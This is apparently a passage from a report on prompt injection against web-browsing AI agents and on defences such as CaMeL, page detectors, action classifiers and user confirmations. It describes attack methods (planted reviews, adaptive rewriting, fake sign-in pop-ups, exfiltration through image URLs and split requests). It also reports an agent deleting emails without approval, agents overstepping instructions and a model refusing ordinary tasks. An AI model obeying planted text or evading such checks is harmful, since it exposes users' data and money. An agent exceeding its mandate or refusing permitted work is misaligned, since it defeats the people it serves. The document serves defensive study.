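There could be victims even if public reports confirmed none. As with ShadowLeak, a theft may leave no trace in the employer's records. A company that discovers a theft may not know that a web page caused it, or may not publish what it knows.

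Some harm would be difficult to discover. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promote job candidates to automated screening systems. If one of them worked, a recruiter would interview one person instead of another, and the rejected candidate would have no reason to suspect a hidden sentence in someone else's application. Likewise, a hotel would have no reason to suspect that it lost bookings because an assistant followed an instruction to review a competitor positively.

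## Which limits on browsing reduce the danger, and what do they cost?

A deployer can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions by training it, marking page text and screening pages. These measures leave most tasks intact, but a persistent attacker can often get past them. A deployer can also limit the damage by restricting what the system can open, what information it has and what it can do. These restrictions still work after the model has followed a planted instruction, but they rule out some of the tasks people want an assistant for.

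### Training the model and marking the page

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by planting instructions in the material for its tasks and rewarding replies that ignore them. Parker (2025), of Chrome's security team, writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google has trained Gemini on known attacks.

A deployer that can't retrain the model can mark the page text instead. A method called spotlighting alters untrusted text so that its origin is obvious throughout. For example, the software might replace every space in a hotel review with an unusual character, and the deployer's instructions would tell the model to treat text in this form only as information. A simpler method repeats the customer's request after the page, so that her request is the last instruction in the context.

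These methods impose little burden, but they guarantee nothing because they depend on what the model has learned, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Still, their tests suggest that newer models resist simple attacks much better. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle email, banking, workplace chat and travel bookings while encountering text planted to divert them. Without added defences, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, an older model. The rate was 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5.

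Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.5 far more often once an attacker could revise them after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions, most of them from real websites, on seven models working as agents. In their original wording, the instructions succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks against GPT-5.5 and on 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5. An automated attacker then used the agent's response to revise each failed instruction, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and 30.7% against Sonnet 5, and it was between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five models.

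A deployer that compared the two models on fixed attacks would have picked GPT-5.5, which was about twice as vulnerable to the adaptive attacker. The attacker got Sonnet 5 to give a wrong answer on 40.6% of tasks, but got it to change something, such as a file or a message, on only 7.9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. An assistant that can act may therefore be less likely to take a harmful action than to give bad advice, although the action will often do more damage.

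Training can also make a model refuse harmless work. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, even with no attack present. The researchers suspect the model associates this test with attacks, so the rate in real products could be much lower.

### Screening pages before the model reads them

A page detector is a classifier that estimates how likely a page is to contain planted instructions, so the software can withhold suspicious pages from the agent. It has to distinguish attacks from legitimate instructions on ordinary pages, such as "sign in to continue" or the steps in a recipe. If its training examples of attacks came mostly from forums and its clean examples from news sites, it might learn to flag forum pages instead of attacks.

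Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, avoided this by building 38,675 pairs of pages. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains a planted instruction. In 32,187 pairs, the instruction came from a page that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the instructions unchanged but rewrote the rest of each page to remove personal details.

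The real attacks in the benchmark come from about 1.09 million pages flagged by a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases. Three language models judged every page twice, and a page was kept if at least four of the six judgements labelled it an attack. Only 5.3% of the pages met this threshold. The benchmark therefore omits attacks that most of these models fail to recognise, so it probably overstates how well detectors work.

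Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the data. They then used the rest to compare it with general models that were given only a written prompt. The table gives results for the page's HTML code and for Markdown, a simpler text format that many agents use.

| Detector | F1 on HTML | False positives on HTML | False positives on Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.35% | 7.40% |
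| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.32% | 15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 20.99% | 21.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 25.32% | 20.98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.03% | 3.77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.92% | 68.66% |

BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per thousand pages to run, while the large general models cost between $19 and $181. Its lead in accuracy is less certain because, unlike the general models, it was trained on pages made the same way as the test pages.

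Even 1.35% is a high false-alarm rate for a browsing system. If a hotel booking takes ten pages and errors are independent, BrowseSafe-Guard would wrongly flag at least one page in about 13% of bookings, and GPT-6 Astra in about 79%. How much this matters depends on what the assistant does after a flag. If it skips the page and reads another review, the customer may never notice. If it ends the task, Astra's false alarms would make the product useless.

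Nearly all of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would also be wrong. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in their scan of the public web, a million pages contain about 8 with planted instructions, and BrowseSafe-Guard would flag around 13,500 clean ones. The number of false flags might be lower in practice, because the clean pages in the benchmark are copies of pages that once carried an attack and may resemble attacks more than ordinary pages do. A deployer can measure the false-flag rate on the pages its own product opens.

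The format also affects detection. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of three formats counted as a detection. Checking several formats would presumably also add false alarms.

The models often followed instructions that they could identify as attacks. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as agents and as classifiers. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when separately asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages. This is a good reason to add a separate screening step, even one that uses the same model as the agent, because a model asked to look for attacks detects some that it would follow during a task such as booking a hotel.

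### When the page asks for something ordinary

An attacker's text is harder to detect when it looks like a normal part of a website. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten websites, including Booking and Amazon. The pop-ups showed familiar messages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, with a button to sign in again. The button led to the attacker's page or downloaded a file. Its destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, and some agents and detectors receive only the screenshot.

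Each site had six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes, which gave 180 pages for agents that use only screenshots and 180 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded the file before any defence stopped it. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and could test up to ten versions of each page, including the original. The table gives attack success rates for agents that received the list.

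| Defence | What it does | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | |
| WASP prompt | Tells the agent to reject instructions that conflict with the user's task | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| WARD-2B | Classifies the page and screenshot | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | Checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | Looks for visual and textual signs of an attack in the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% |

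SnapGuard's good result on the original pop-ups was largely accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots triggered. Once the attacker could change the background, most attacks succeeded.

Against the 11 defences for this kind of agent, adapted pop-ups succeeded 92% of the time, but the original pop-ups already averaged about 81%. The benchmark is therefore mainly evidence that the defences weren't built for this kind of attack. Several of them had stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The attacks also worked on two other models of modest size, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them on the large models behind most commercial browser agents.

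False alarms were a problem mainly for the more protective defences. None of the detectors raised an alarm in 60 runs on harmless pages, but DeAction did in 43 of 60. The researchers then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which cut the success rate of the original pop-ups from 87% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 76.7% of similar pop-ups that carried legitimate notices, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks, much as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 learned to treat whole subjects as safe. Such a detector would stop an agent on many ordinary shopping sites.

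Adaptive attackers have also beaten better-known defences. Zhang and colleagues note that in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported getting past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### CaMeL: a plan that no web page can change

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assume that a model will sometimes follow instructions in the text it reads. Their system, CaMeL, therefore uses two models, and the one that plans the actions never reads web pages.

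In the hotel example, the first model receives the customer's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A simplified version might be:

```
reviews = open_page(hotel_aurora_reviews)
quiet = ask_reader("Do guests find it quiet? Yes or no.", reviews)
price = get_price("Hotel Aurora", "12-14 March", "double")
if quiet == "yes" and price <= 300:
    book("Hotel Aurora", "12-14 March", "double", card_on_file)
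```

The software then runs the program line by line. It fetches the reviews and stores them under a name, without passing the text back to the first model. On the second line, it gives the reviews to another model, here called the reader, which answers the question but has no tools. If a review contains an instruction for AI assistants to register the guest on another website, the reader may try to comply, but it can only return an answer. The program contains no step that opens that website, and the review cannot add one.

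A fixed plan isn't enough protection if a web page supplies some of the details. Suppose the customer also asked the assistant to email her arrival time to the front desk, using the address on the hotel's website. The plan would include an email, and an attacker who could edit the page could redirect it by changing the address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it, and a value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the deployer's policy. A policy might forbid sending the customer's details to an address that came from a web page unless she approves it.

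CaMeL can't detect false reviews. If a hotel's owner posts ten reviews falsely saying the hotel is quiet, the reader will probably answer "yes", and the assistant will follow its program and book a noisy room. A competitor could also prevent a booking by posting false complaints about noise. In both cases the page only affects which of the program's existing steps run, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. CaMeL also can't prevent a page from making a summary wrong, though it can stop the page from sending that summary to a stranger.

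Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while an undefended system completed 84%. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the test's prompt injections. Seven percentage points is a small loss for that much protection, but AgentDojo's tasks use a fixed set of tools, which suits CaMeL because it has to plan in advance.

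CaMeL reduced task completion more in a newer test. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tried it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had any results. If the Hotel Aurora's page says it is closed in March and recommends its sister hotel, an ordinary agent can look up the sister hotel. CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that. Some agents in the test also received data for the wrong period and carried on, because the program contained no check for this. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add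 it to every tool's description.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a lead agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The lead agent passed the summary to a messaging agent along with the planted text. The messaging agent treated everything from the lead agent as trusted instructions, so its own planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

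Every agent had followed its own plan, but the text had gained authority as it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers' solution is to send instructions and data separately and have the software reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. In the adapted AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. These tests used no policies on data, so the last result shows that no attack changed what the agents did, but not how well labels would stop data from going to the wrong place. The software's labelling also has known gaps. For example, it can miss cases where an untrusted page affects a value only by determining which branch of the program runs.

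### Meta's Rule of Two

A deployer can apply a cruder version of the same idea without building a special system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and recommends that an agent have at most two of them in a session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise, for example by approving actions. Meta considers this necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

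Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful actions, such as booking the penthouse. The assistant can charge the customer's card, which means it has access to something sensitive and can change something. Under the rule, it therefore shouldn't also read strangers' reviews without supervision.

CaMeL lets one system have all three properties and controls how data moves between its parts, while Meta's rule takes away a whole property. Meta's approach is easier to build and check but rules out more tasks. In Meta's example, a public travel assistant searches the web and has the user's private information. To limit the third property, the assistant asks the user to confirm every booking or payment and doesn't open web addresses it has composed itself.

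That assistant can still spend money, so its safety depends largely on how carefully users read the confirmation. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it. It also says the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply.

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through a task. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A travel company could similarly split a booking into two sessions, one that reads reviews without any customer data and another that books without reading web pages. However, the first session has to pass something to the second. A "yes" or "no" is much safer than a free-text summary, which can carry a planted instruction, as happened with the messaging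 agent.

### Settings for web access

Most deployers will start with the settings their provider offers. Each blocks or restricts some of the traffic between the system and the web: content coming in, data going out, and actions on other people's systems.

| Setting | What it closes | Tasks it ends | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web access | All three flows through the web | Anything that needs current public information, unless the deployer supplies it | Instructions in emails, uploaded files and pasted text |
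| Stored index | Requests to outside sites, and actions there | Checking live prices and free rooms, filling in forms | Planted text in stored copies, false answers |
| Allowlist of sites | Contact with every other site | Open-ended research, comparison with unlisted hotels | Hostile comments on allowed sites, data posted there |
| Only addresses from the user or a search | Data placed in a newly composed address | Opening pages whose address the model has to work out | Hostile pages among the search results |
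| Logged-out browsing | Access to the user's accounts | Reading her email, using a saved card or member price | Leaks of anything in the request, false answers, actions that need no login |
| Limits on the sites one task may touch | Data passing to and from unrelated sites | Tasks that need a site nobody foresaw | Attacks on a site that the task requires |
| Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT | Live web requests and several other routes out | Agent tasks, Deep Research, shopping | Planted text in cached pages and files, and any apps an administrator allows |

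Switching off web access is right for a system that doesn't need it, such as the tool that assigns invoices to accounting codes. That tool would still be exposed to instructions hidden in the invoices, since they come from strangers. The hotel assistant would be much less useful without the web, though the company could still supply prices and room availability from its own booking system.

A stored index suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as which district of Lisbon is quiet at night. The assistant would also need a booking tool to find a room for March.

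### Allowed sites with hostile comments

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting that limits internet access to an allowlist of approved sites, and another that limits the types of request it can send. Allowlists work best where a task needs only a few sites whose owners write all the content, such as when a coding agent consults only the official manual for a programming language.

A deployer that judges a site by its owner's reputation would miss the risk from text posted by strangers, which many useful sites publish. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the planted instruction is in user-generated content on 9,960 of the 38,675 attacked pages (26%) and in the body of a shared document on another 22%. Khodayari and colleagues found that visitors wrote a far smaller share of the instructions, but their scan didn't cover most social media or pages behind logins.

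An allowed site can also receive stolen data. The attack on Comet began with a comment on Reddit and ended with the agent posting the user's login code as a reply there. An allowlist containing Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity would have permitted every step. Letting the agent read Reddit but not post there would have stopped the theft, so a deployer should decide separately which sites the system may read and where it may type or submit anything.

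### Known addresses and empty browsers

To prevent leaks through web addresses, Anthropic's fetch tool can't open addresses that the model composed, and Meta recommends a similar limit for its travel assistant. This also blocks some ordinary requests. Many booking sites put the dates in the address of the page that lists free rooms, so the assistant couldn't go straight to the page for 12 to 14 March unless a search result or another page linked to it.

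Limiting the assistant to known addresses doesn't reduce its exposure to hostile pages, since an attacker's page can appear in search results like any other. Which known address the assistant opens can also reveal private information, just as selecting a hotel filter can reveal a medical appointment. Links in a reply need separate checks, because a user can click an address that the assistant could not open.

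Logged-out browsing removes the main danger of a browser agent, which is that websites can't distinguish its clicks from the user's. For an agent that does research on the web, Meta recommends running the browser in a sandbox without the user's saved sessions and giving the agent little private information beyond the request itself. The request may still contain private information that the agent could leak, such as a customer's need for a quiet room after chemotherapy, so Meta also suggests telling users how the agent might share their data.

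Logging the agent out barely affects its ability to compare hotels, but it prevents the agent from using the user's loyalty account or changing an existing booking. The user can do those steps herself, which seems to work well for occasional bookings but poorly for an employee who arranges thirty trips a week.

### Chrome's limits for each task

Google designed a less restrictive method for Chrome's agent, which works in the user's own browser, where she may be logged in to many sites. As Parker describes it, the browser keeps two lists of origins for each session, one whose pages the agent may read and one whose pages it may also click and type on. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a separate component that hasn't been exposed to web content decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task.

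For the Lisbon trip, the review site could be on the reading list and the hotel's site on the list of sites where the agent may type. The customer's email would be on neither. A planted review could contain instructions to copy her messages, but the agent couldn't get them through the browser. The design also hides embedded content from unlisted sites, so an advertisement from one of those sites on the review page would never reach the model. Any web address that the model composes has to match a known public one.

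The hotel's site remains a weak point, because the agent has to read it, type the customer's details into it and pay there. If the site publishes guest reviews, an attacker can post instructions on the page where the agent has the most power. Chrome therefore also asks the user to confirm purchases and some other actions.

When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome had only a simpler version that tracked the sites where the agent could both read and act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini could read content embedded from another site, which the full design is meant to prevent. Google started with the simpler version because it couldn't tell how often the limits would interrupt legitimate tasks. A task such as "find out why my parcel is late" may lead from a shop to a courier to a customs office, and a component that has to approve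 each site will sometimes block one the agent needs.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that combines several restrictions. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts from June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not display images in its replies.

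These restrictions cover routes that earlier attacks used. EchoLeak sent data out of Microsoft's Copilot through an image that loaded automatically, and ShadowLeak got ChatGPT's Deep Research to open a web address containing data from private emails. Lockdown Mode would make both the image and Deep Research unavailable to an attacker. The software enforces these limits regardless of what the model generates, so an attacker can't get around them by rewording a planted instruction.

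Such strong protection also removes a lot of functionality. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that ChatGPT's personal finance feature and shopping agents stop working because they depend on live connections to other services. Someone planning a trip could ask about Lisbon but couldn't have ChatGPT book a room there. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, which is meant for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That fits the evidence that planted instructions are rare on public pages but much more dangerous to people an attacker has targeted.

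OpenAI also states that, in Lockdown Mode, cached pages and uploaded files can still contain planted instructions that make a reply wrong. In a company account, an administrator can allow particular apps and actions. If an allowed app can send email, an attacker may regain a way to send data out.

### A cheaper arrangement for the hotel assistant

The travel company can keep taking bookings and still get much of this protection by splitting each booking into two sessions, one that reads the web and one that books. The first could return only a hotel's name, chosen from a fixed list, and a "yes" or "no" for whether guests find it quiet. The second could then check the price and book through the company's own tool.

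A planted review could no longer obtain the customer's details or charge her card for the penthouse, but it could still make the first session answer "yes" about a hotel above a nightclub. The assistant would also lose some abilities that depend on free text, such as following a hotel's instructions for arranging a late arrival. For those tasks, the company could show the customer the hotel's web page and let her send the email herself.

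## Can checks on output stop the harm that a web page sets in motion?

Some tasks require the same system to read a page and act on it, such as emailing the Hotel Aurora to arrange a late arrival, as its website instructs. The travel company can still check each action before it takes effect, but a content filter is poorly suited to checking actions.

If the assistant follows the instructions in the planted review and registers the customer on another website, its tool call contains her name, her email address and two dates in March. None of this is violent or sexual, so a filter for harmful content would let it through. The real booking call, which the customer wants to succeed, contains much the same details. The two calls differ in who receives the details and whether she asked for the call.

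Checking the final reply doesn't help much either. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had a small open model summarise web pages that carried planted instructions to send out a secret. The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks because the data had left in a web request and the summary looked normal. The attack success rate is a poor guide to commercial assistants, because the researchers used a weak model and put the secret directly in its context. The miss rate probably applies more widely, since a reply doesn't have to mention what the agent did along the way.

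### What the checker has to know

To judge whether an action serves the user's request, a checker needs the request in the user's own words, the exact action with its recipient and data, and any limits the deployer has set. It could then reject the registration, because the customer asked for a room at the Hotel Aurora and never mentioned the other site.

Sometimes the checker also needs to know where a detail came from. If the customer didn't give the front desk's email address, the assistant has to find it online. An address from the hotel's contact page and one from a hostile review may look equally plausible. The checker can tell them apart only by reading the page text, but that text can mislead the checker too.

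No checker of this kind can tell whether the reviews are true. If false praise leads the assistant to book a noisy room, the booking still matches the request.

### Links and images

Opening a web address is the easiest action to check, because software can look up the address without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT does this. Before an agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, the software looks for the exact address in an index of public web pages. A crawler builds the index without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the address isn't there, the software directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

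OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. A trusted site can also receive stolen data, as Reddit did in the attack on Comet. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which one planted email made an email assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google form. The assistant was allowed to load images from the Google domain that hosted the form, and requesting an "image" was enough to submit the data. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

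Deployers that don't need outside images can block them. Microsoft did so for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, whose author had reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI.

OpenAI's check covers only data in the address. If the website in the planted review had an ordinary public address, the assistant could open it and then type the customer's details into a form. Stopping that requires a check on what the assistant submits.

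### Scanning what leaves

Data-loss scanning searches outgoing text and files for private information. Companies already use it on their employees' uploads, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes how Google is extending it to browser agents in the business version of Chrome. An agent there also can't export data its user isn't authorised to export. Berschadski gives no detection rates.

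Scanning works best for data that should almost never leave, such as passwords. The customer's name and travel dates have to reach the hotel, so the scanner also needs a rule about recipients. Anthropic uses such a rule in Claude Code, its coding agent. Sending code to a company's private storage is routine, but sending it to public storage may be a leak, so the software checks the destination first.

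A scanner that examines each request separately can miss data that leaves in pieces. In tests by Lan and colleagues, splitting the secret across several requests cut the leakage measured in a single request by 73% and got past simple scanners. To address this, a scanner could keep a running record of what a task has sent to each recipient. Limits on which sites the agent could contact, and checks on redirects, don't depend on recognising the secret, and they were considerably more effective than defences in the prompt.

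### A reviewer that never sees the page

Chrome's agent has a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the agent proposes. As Parker describes it, the critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so instructions planted in a review can't reach it directly. If the critic vetoes an action, the agent gets feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

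An attacker can still try to make the agent propose an action that looks relevant. Registering a guest to get a lower price is plausibly part of booking a hotel, so the critic has to distinguish an action the user authorised from one that is merely related to her goal. Parker reports no success rates for the critic.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of a similar check, a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions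 could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the version history. A hotel assistant could make the same mistake if a customer told it to "sort out" her booking and it cancelled the room.

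Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less information. It caught less overreach when it was also given the agent's explanations and the tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested. The chosen design can't distinguish a detail the agent found in a tool result from one it invented, so it would be unreliable for the front desk's email address.

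Researchers have tried other compromises. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and predicts which actions the task will need. Actions that exactly match the prediction go ahead, and a language model judges small differences, such as a date in another format. That model also reads the agent's reasoning, which a planted instruction may already have influenced. *SIEVE* (2025) uses a model only for actions that depart from the expected sequence, because reviewing every action with a model is slow and expensive.

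*ActGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its verifier reads everything the tools have returned and looks for the passage that may have prompted the action, so that the software can mask that passage. This could reveal that an email address came from a hostile review, but it also exposes the verifier to the attacker's text. The verifier is instructed to treat that text as untrusted, but the same kind of protection sometimes fails for the agent.

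Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with such checks on and off. The testers made 720 attempts, ten for each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, 137 attempts (19.03%) succeeded with full access and 42 (5.83%) with OpenAI's automatic review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the extra safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checks to prevent.

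The result for Sol is therefore better evidence that reviewing actions helps. It probably overstates the protection against an adaptive attacker, because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's check.

### Confirmations that people don't read

The user knows what she wanted, so she ought to be the best judge of an agent's action. Chrome's agent asks her to confirm purchases, visits to banking or medical sites, and sign-ins with a saved password, but this only helps if she reads the requests.

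Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

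Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone spending 300 euros of her own money may read the prompts more carefully. Still, refusals fell as the prompts accumulated, which suggests that asking less often would help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so people don't approve everything automatically.

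*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because people tire, a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. Unclear prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions had been approved automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. (Some reports fell into both groups.)

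The hotel assistant's confirmation should therefore state the hotel, dates, price and payment recipient. The software should take these from the actual tool call, not from the agent's description of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A company with its own reviewers can also plant known errors to test whether the reviewers are still paying attention, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

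The software also has to enforce the confirmation. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that her inbox was so large that the system condensed the conversation and lost this instruction. The agent then deleted and archived hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. If the email tool had required her approval for every deletion, it would have blocked the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

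### The warning that came too late

The security firm Salt Labs tested Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts, with emails containing planted instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in one test, Manus ran code from an email and warned the user only afterwards. The researchers' code was harmless, and Salt Labs says the attack no longer works. Manus's warning was correct, but it didn't prevent the attack because a check has to finish before the action it is meant to stop.

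For the hotel assistant, this means checking each payment before the booking software receives it and each web address before anything loads from it. If the provider runs the web tool, as Anthropic does with its fetch tool, the deployer has to rely on the provider's checks or switch the tool off.

### Why layers help less than their miss rates suggest

Suppose one check misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that only 1% get through, but the correct calculation is:

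P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second check misses 10% of the attacks that the first one missed only if the checks' errors are independent. If it misses half of them instead, 10% × 50% = 5% of all attacks get through both checks. The second check can still miss only 10% of all attacks, because it may do better on the ones that the first check catches.

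Anthropic's study with paid testers makes it possible to measure such an overlap. The table gives the number of dangerous commands in each group.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the errors were independent, people would have refused about 13.6%, or 16, of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed. They refused 6. Adding a person would have cut the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Perhaps some of these commands looked routine, so both the person and the classifier allowed them.

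Checks built on similar models may share weaknesses too. Chrome's agent and its critic both use Gemini, so the critic may approve a bad action for the same reason the agent proposed it. An adaptive attacker can exploit this overlap by revising an attack until it gets past every layer.

Checks that use different information should be less likely to fail on the same attack. One component of Claude Code scans web pages and other tool results for planted instructions, while its action classifier never sees those results. Anthropic argues that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either one alone. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often both fail on the same attack. A fixed limit, such as a ban on contacting unlisted sites, is even more independent because no wording on a page can change it.

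Extra layers also produce more false alarms. At Claude Code's rate of 0.4% per action, a task with 50 checked actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Claude Code makes false alarms tolerable by telling the blocked agent to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user, which also limits how often a hijacked agent can try again. Layers that interrupt people need more care, because a user who is warned about every unfamiliar link may be less attentive when a payment appears.

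### Controls for three deployments

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) points out that an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous when misused). Deployers can choose controls by looking for both.

For a public chatbot without web access, the main risks are users who want forbidden material and replies that are harmful or wrong without any attack. The deployer should spend most of its effort on an output filter that reads the whole conversation and, for the most severe categories, checks text before releasing it. If the chatbot answers questions about refunds or other company policies, it should use approved passages. An action reviewer would have nothing to review. Users can still paste in text containing planted instructions, so the product shouldn't automatically load outside images in its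 replies.

A research assistant that reads the open web but holds no private data will eventually encounter hostile text, so the deployer should limit what that text can make it do. The assistant should browse without accounts, open only addresses from a search or public index, and be unable to submit forms. Blocking forms matters even without private accounts, because the conversation itself may be sensitive. In Brave's test of Tabstack, the agent sent the conversation to a stranger through a form.

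A page detector is worth adding if a false alarm only makes the assistant skip to another source. Asking the user to approve each page would mostly teach her to click "yes". The remaining danger is a false or one-sided answer, which none of the action checks can detect. The assistant should link each important claim to its source and look for independent sources when a mistake would be costly. If the public can use the assistant, it still needs a content filter.

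When an agent has access to the user's email and browser, anyone who knows her address can supply the source, and her accounts contain many sinks. Such access is already common. According to a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 33% to their browsers.

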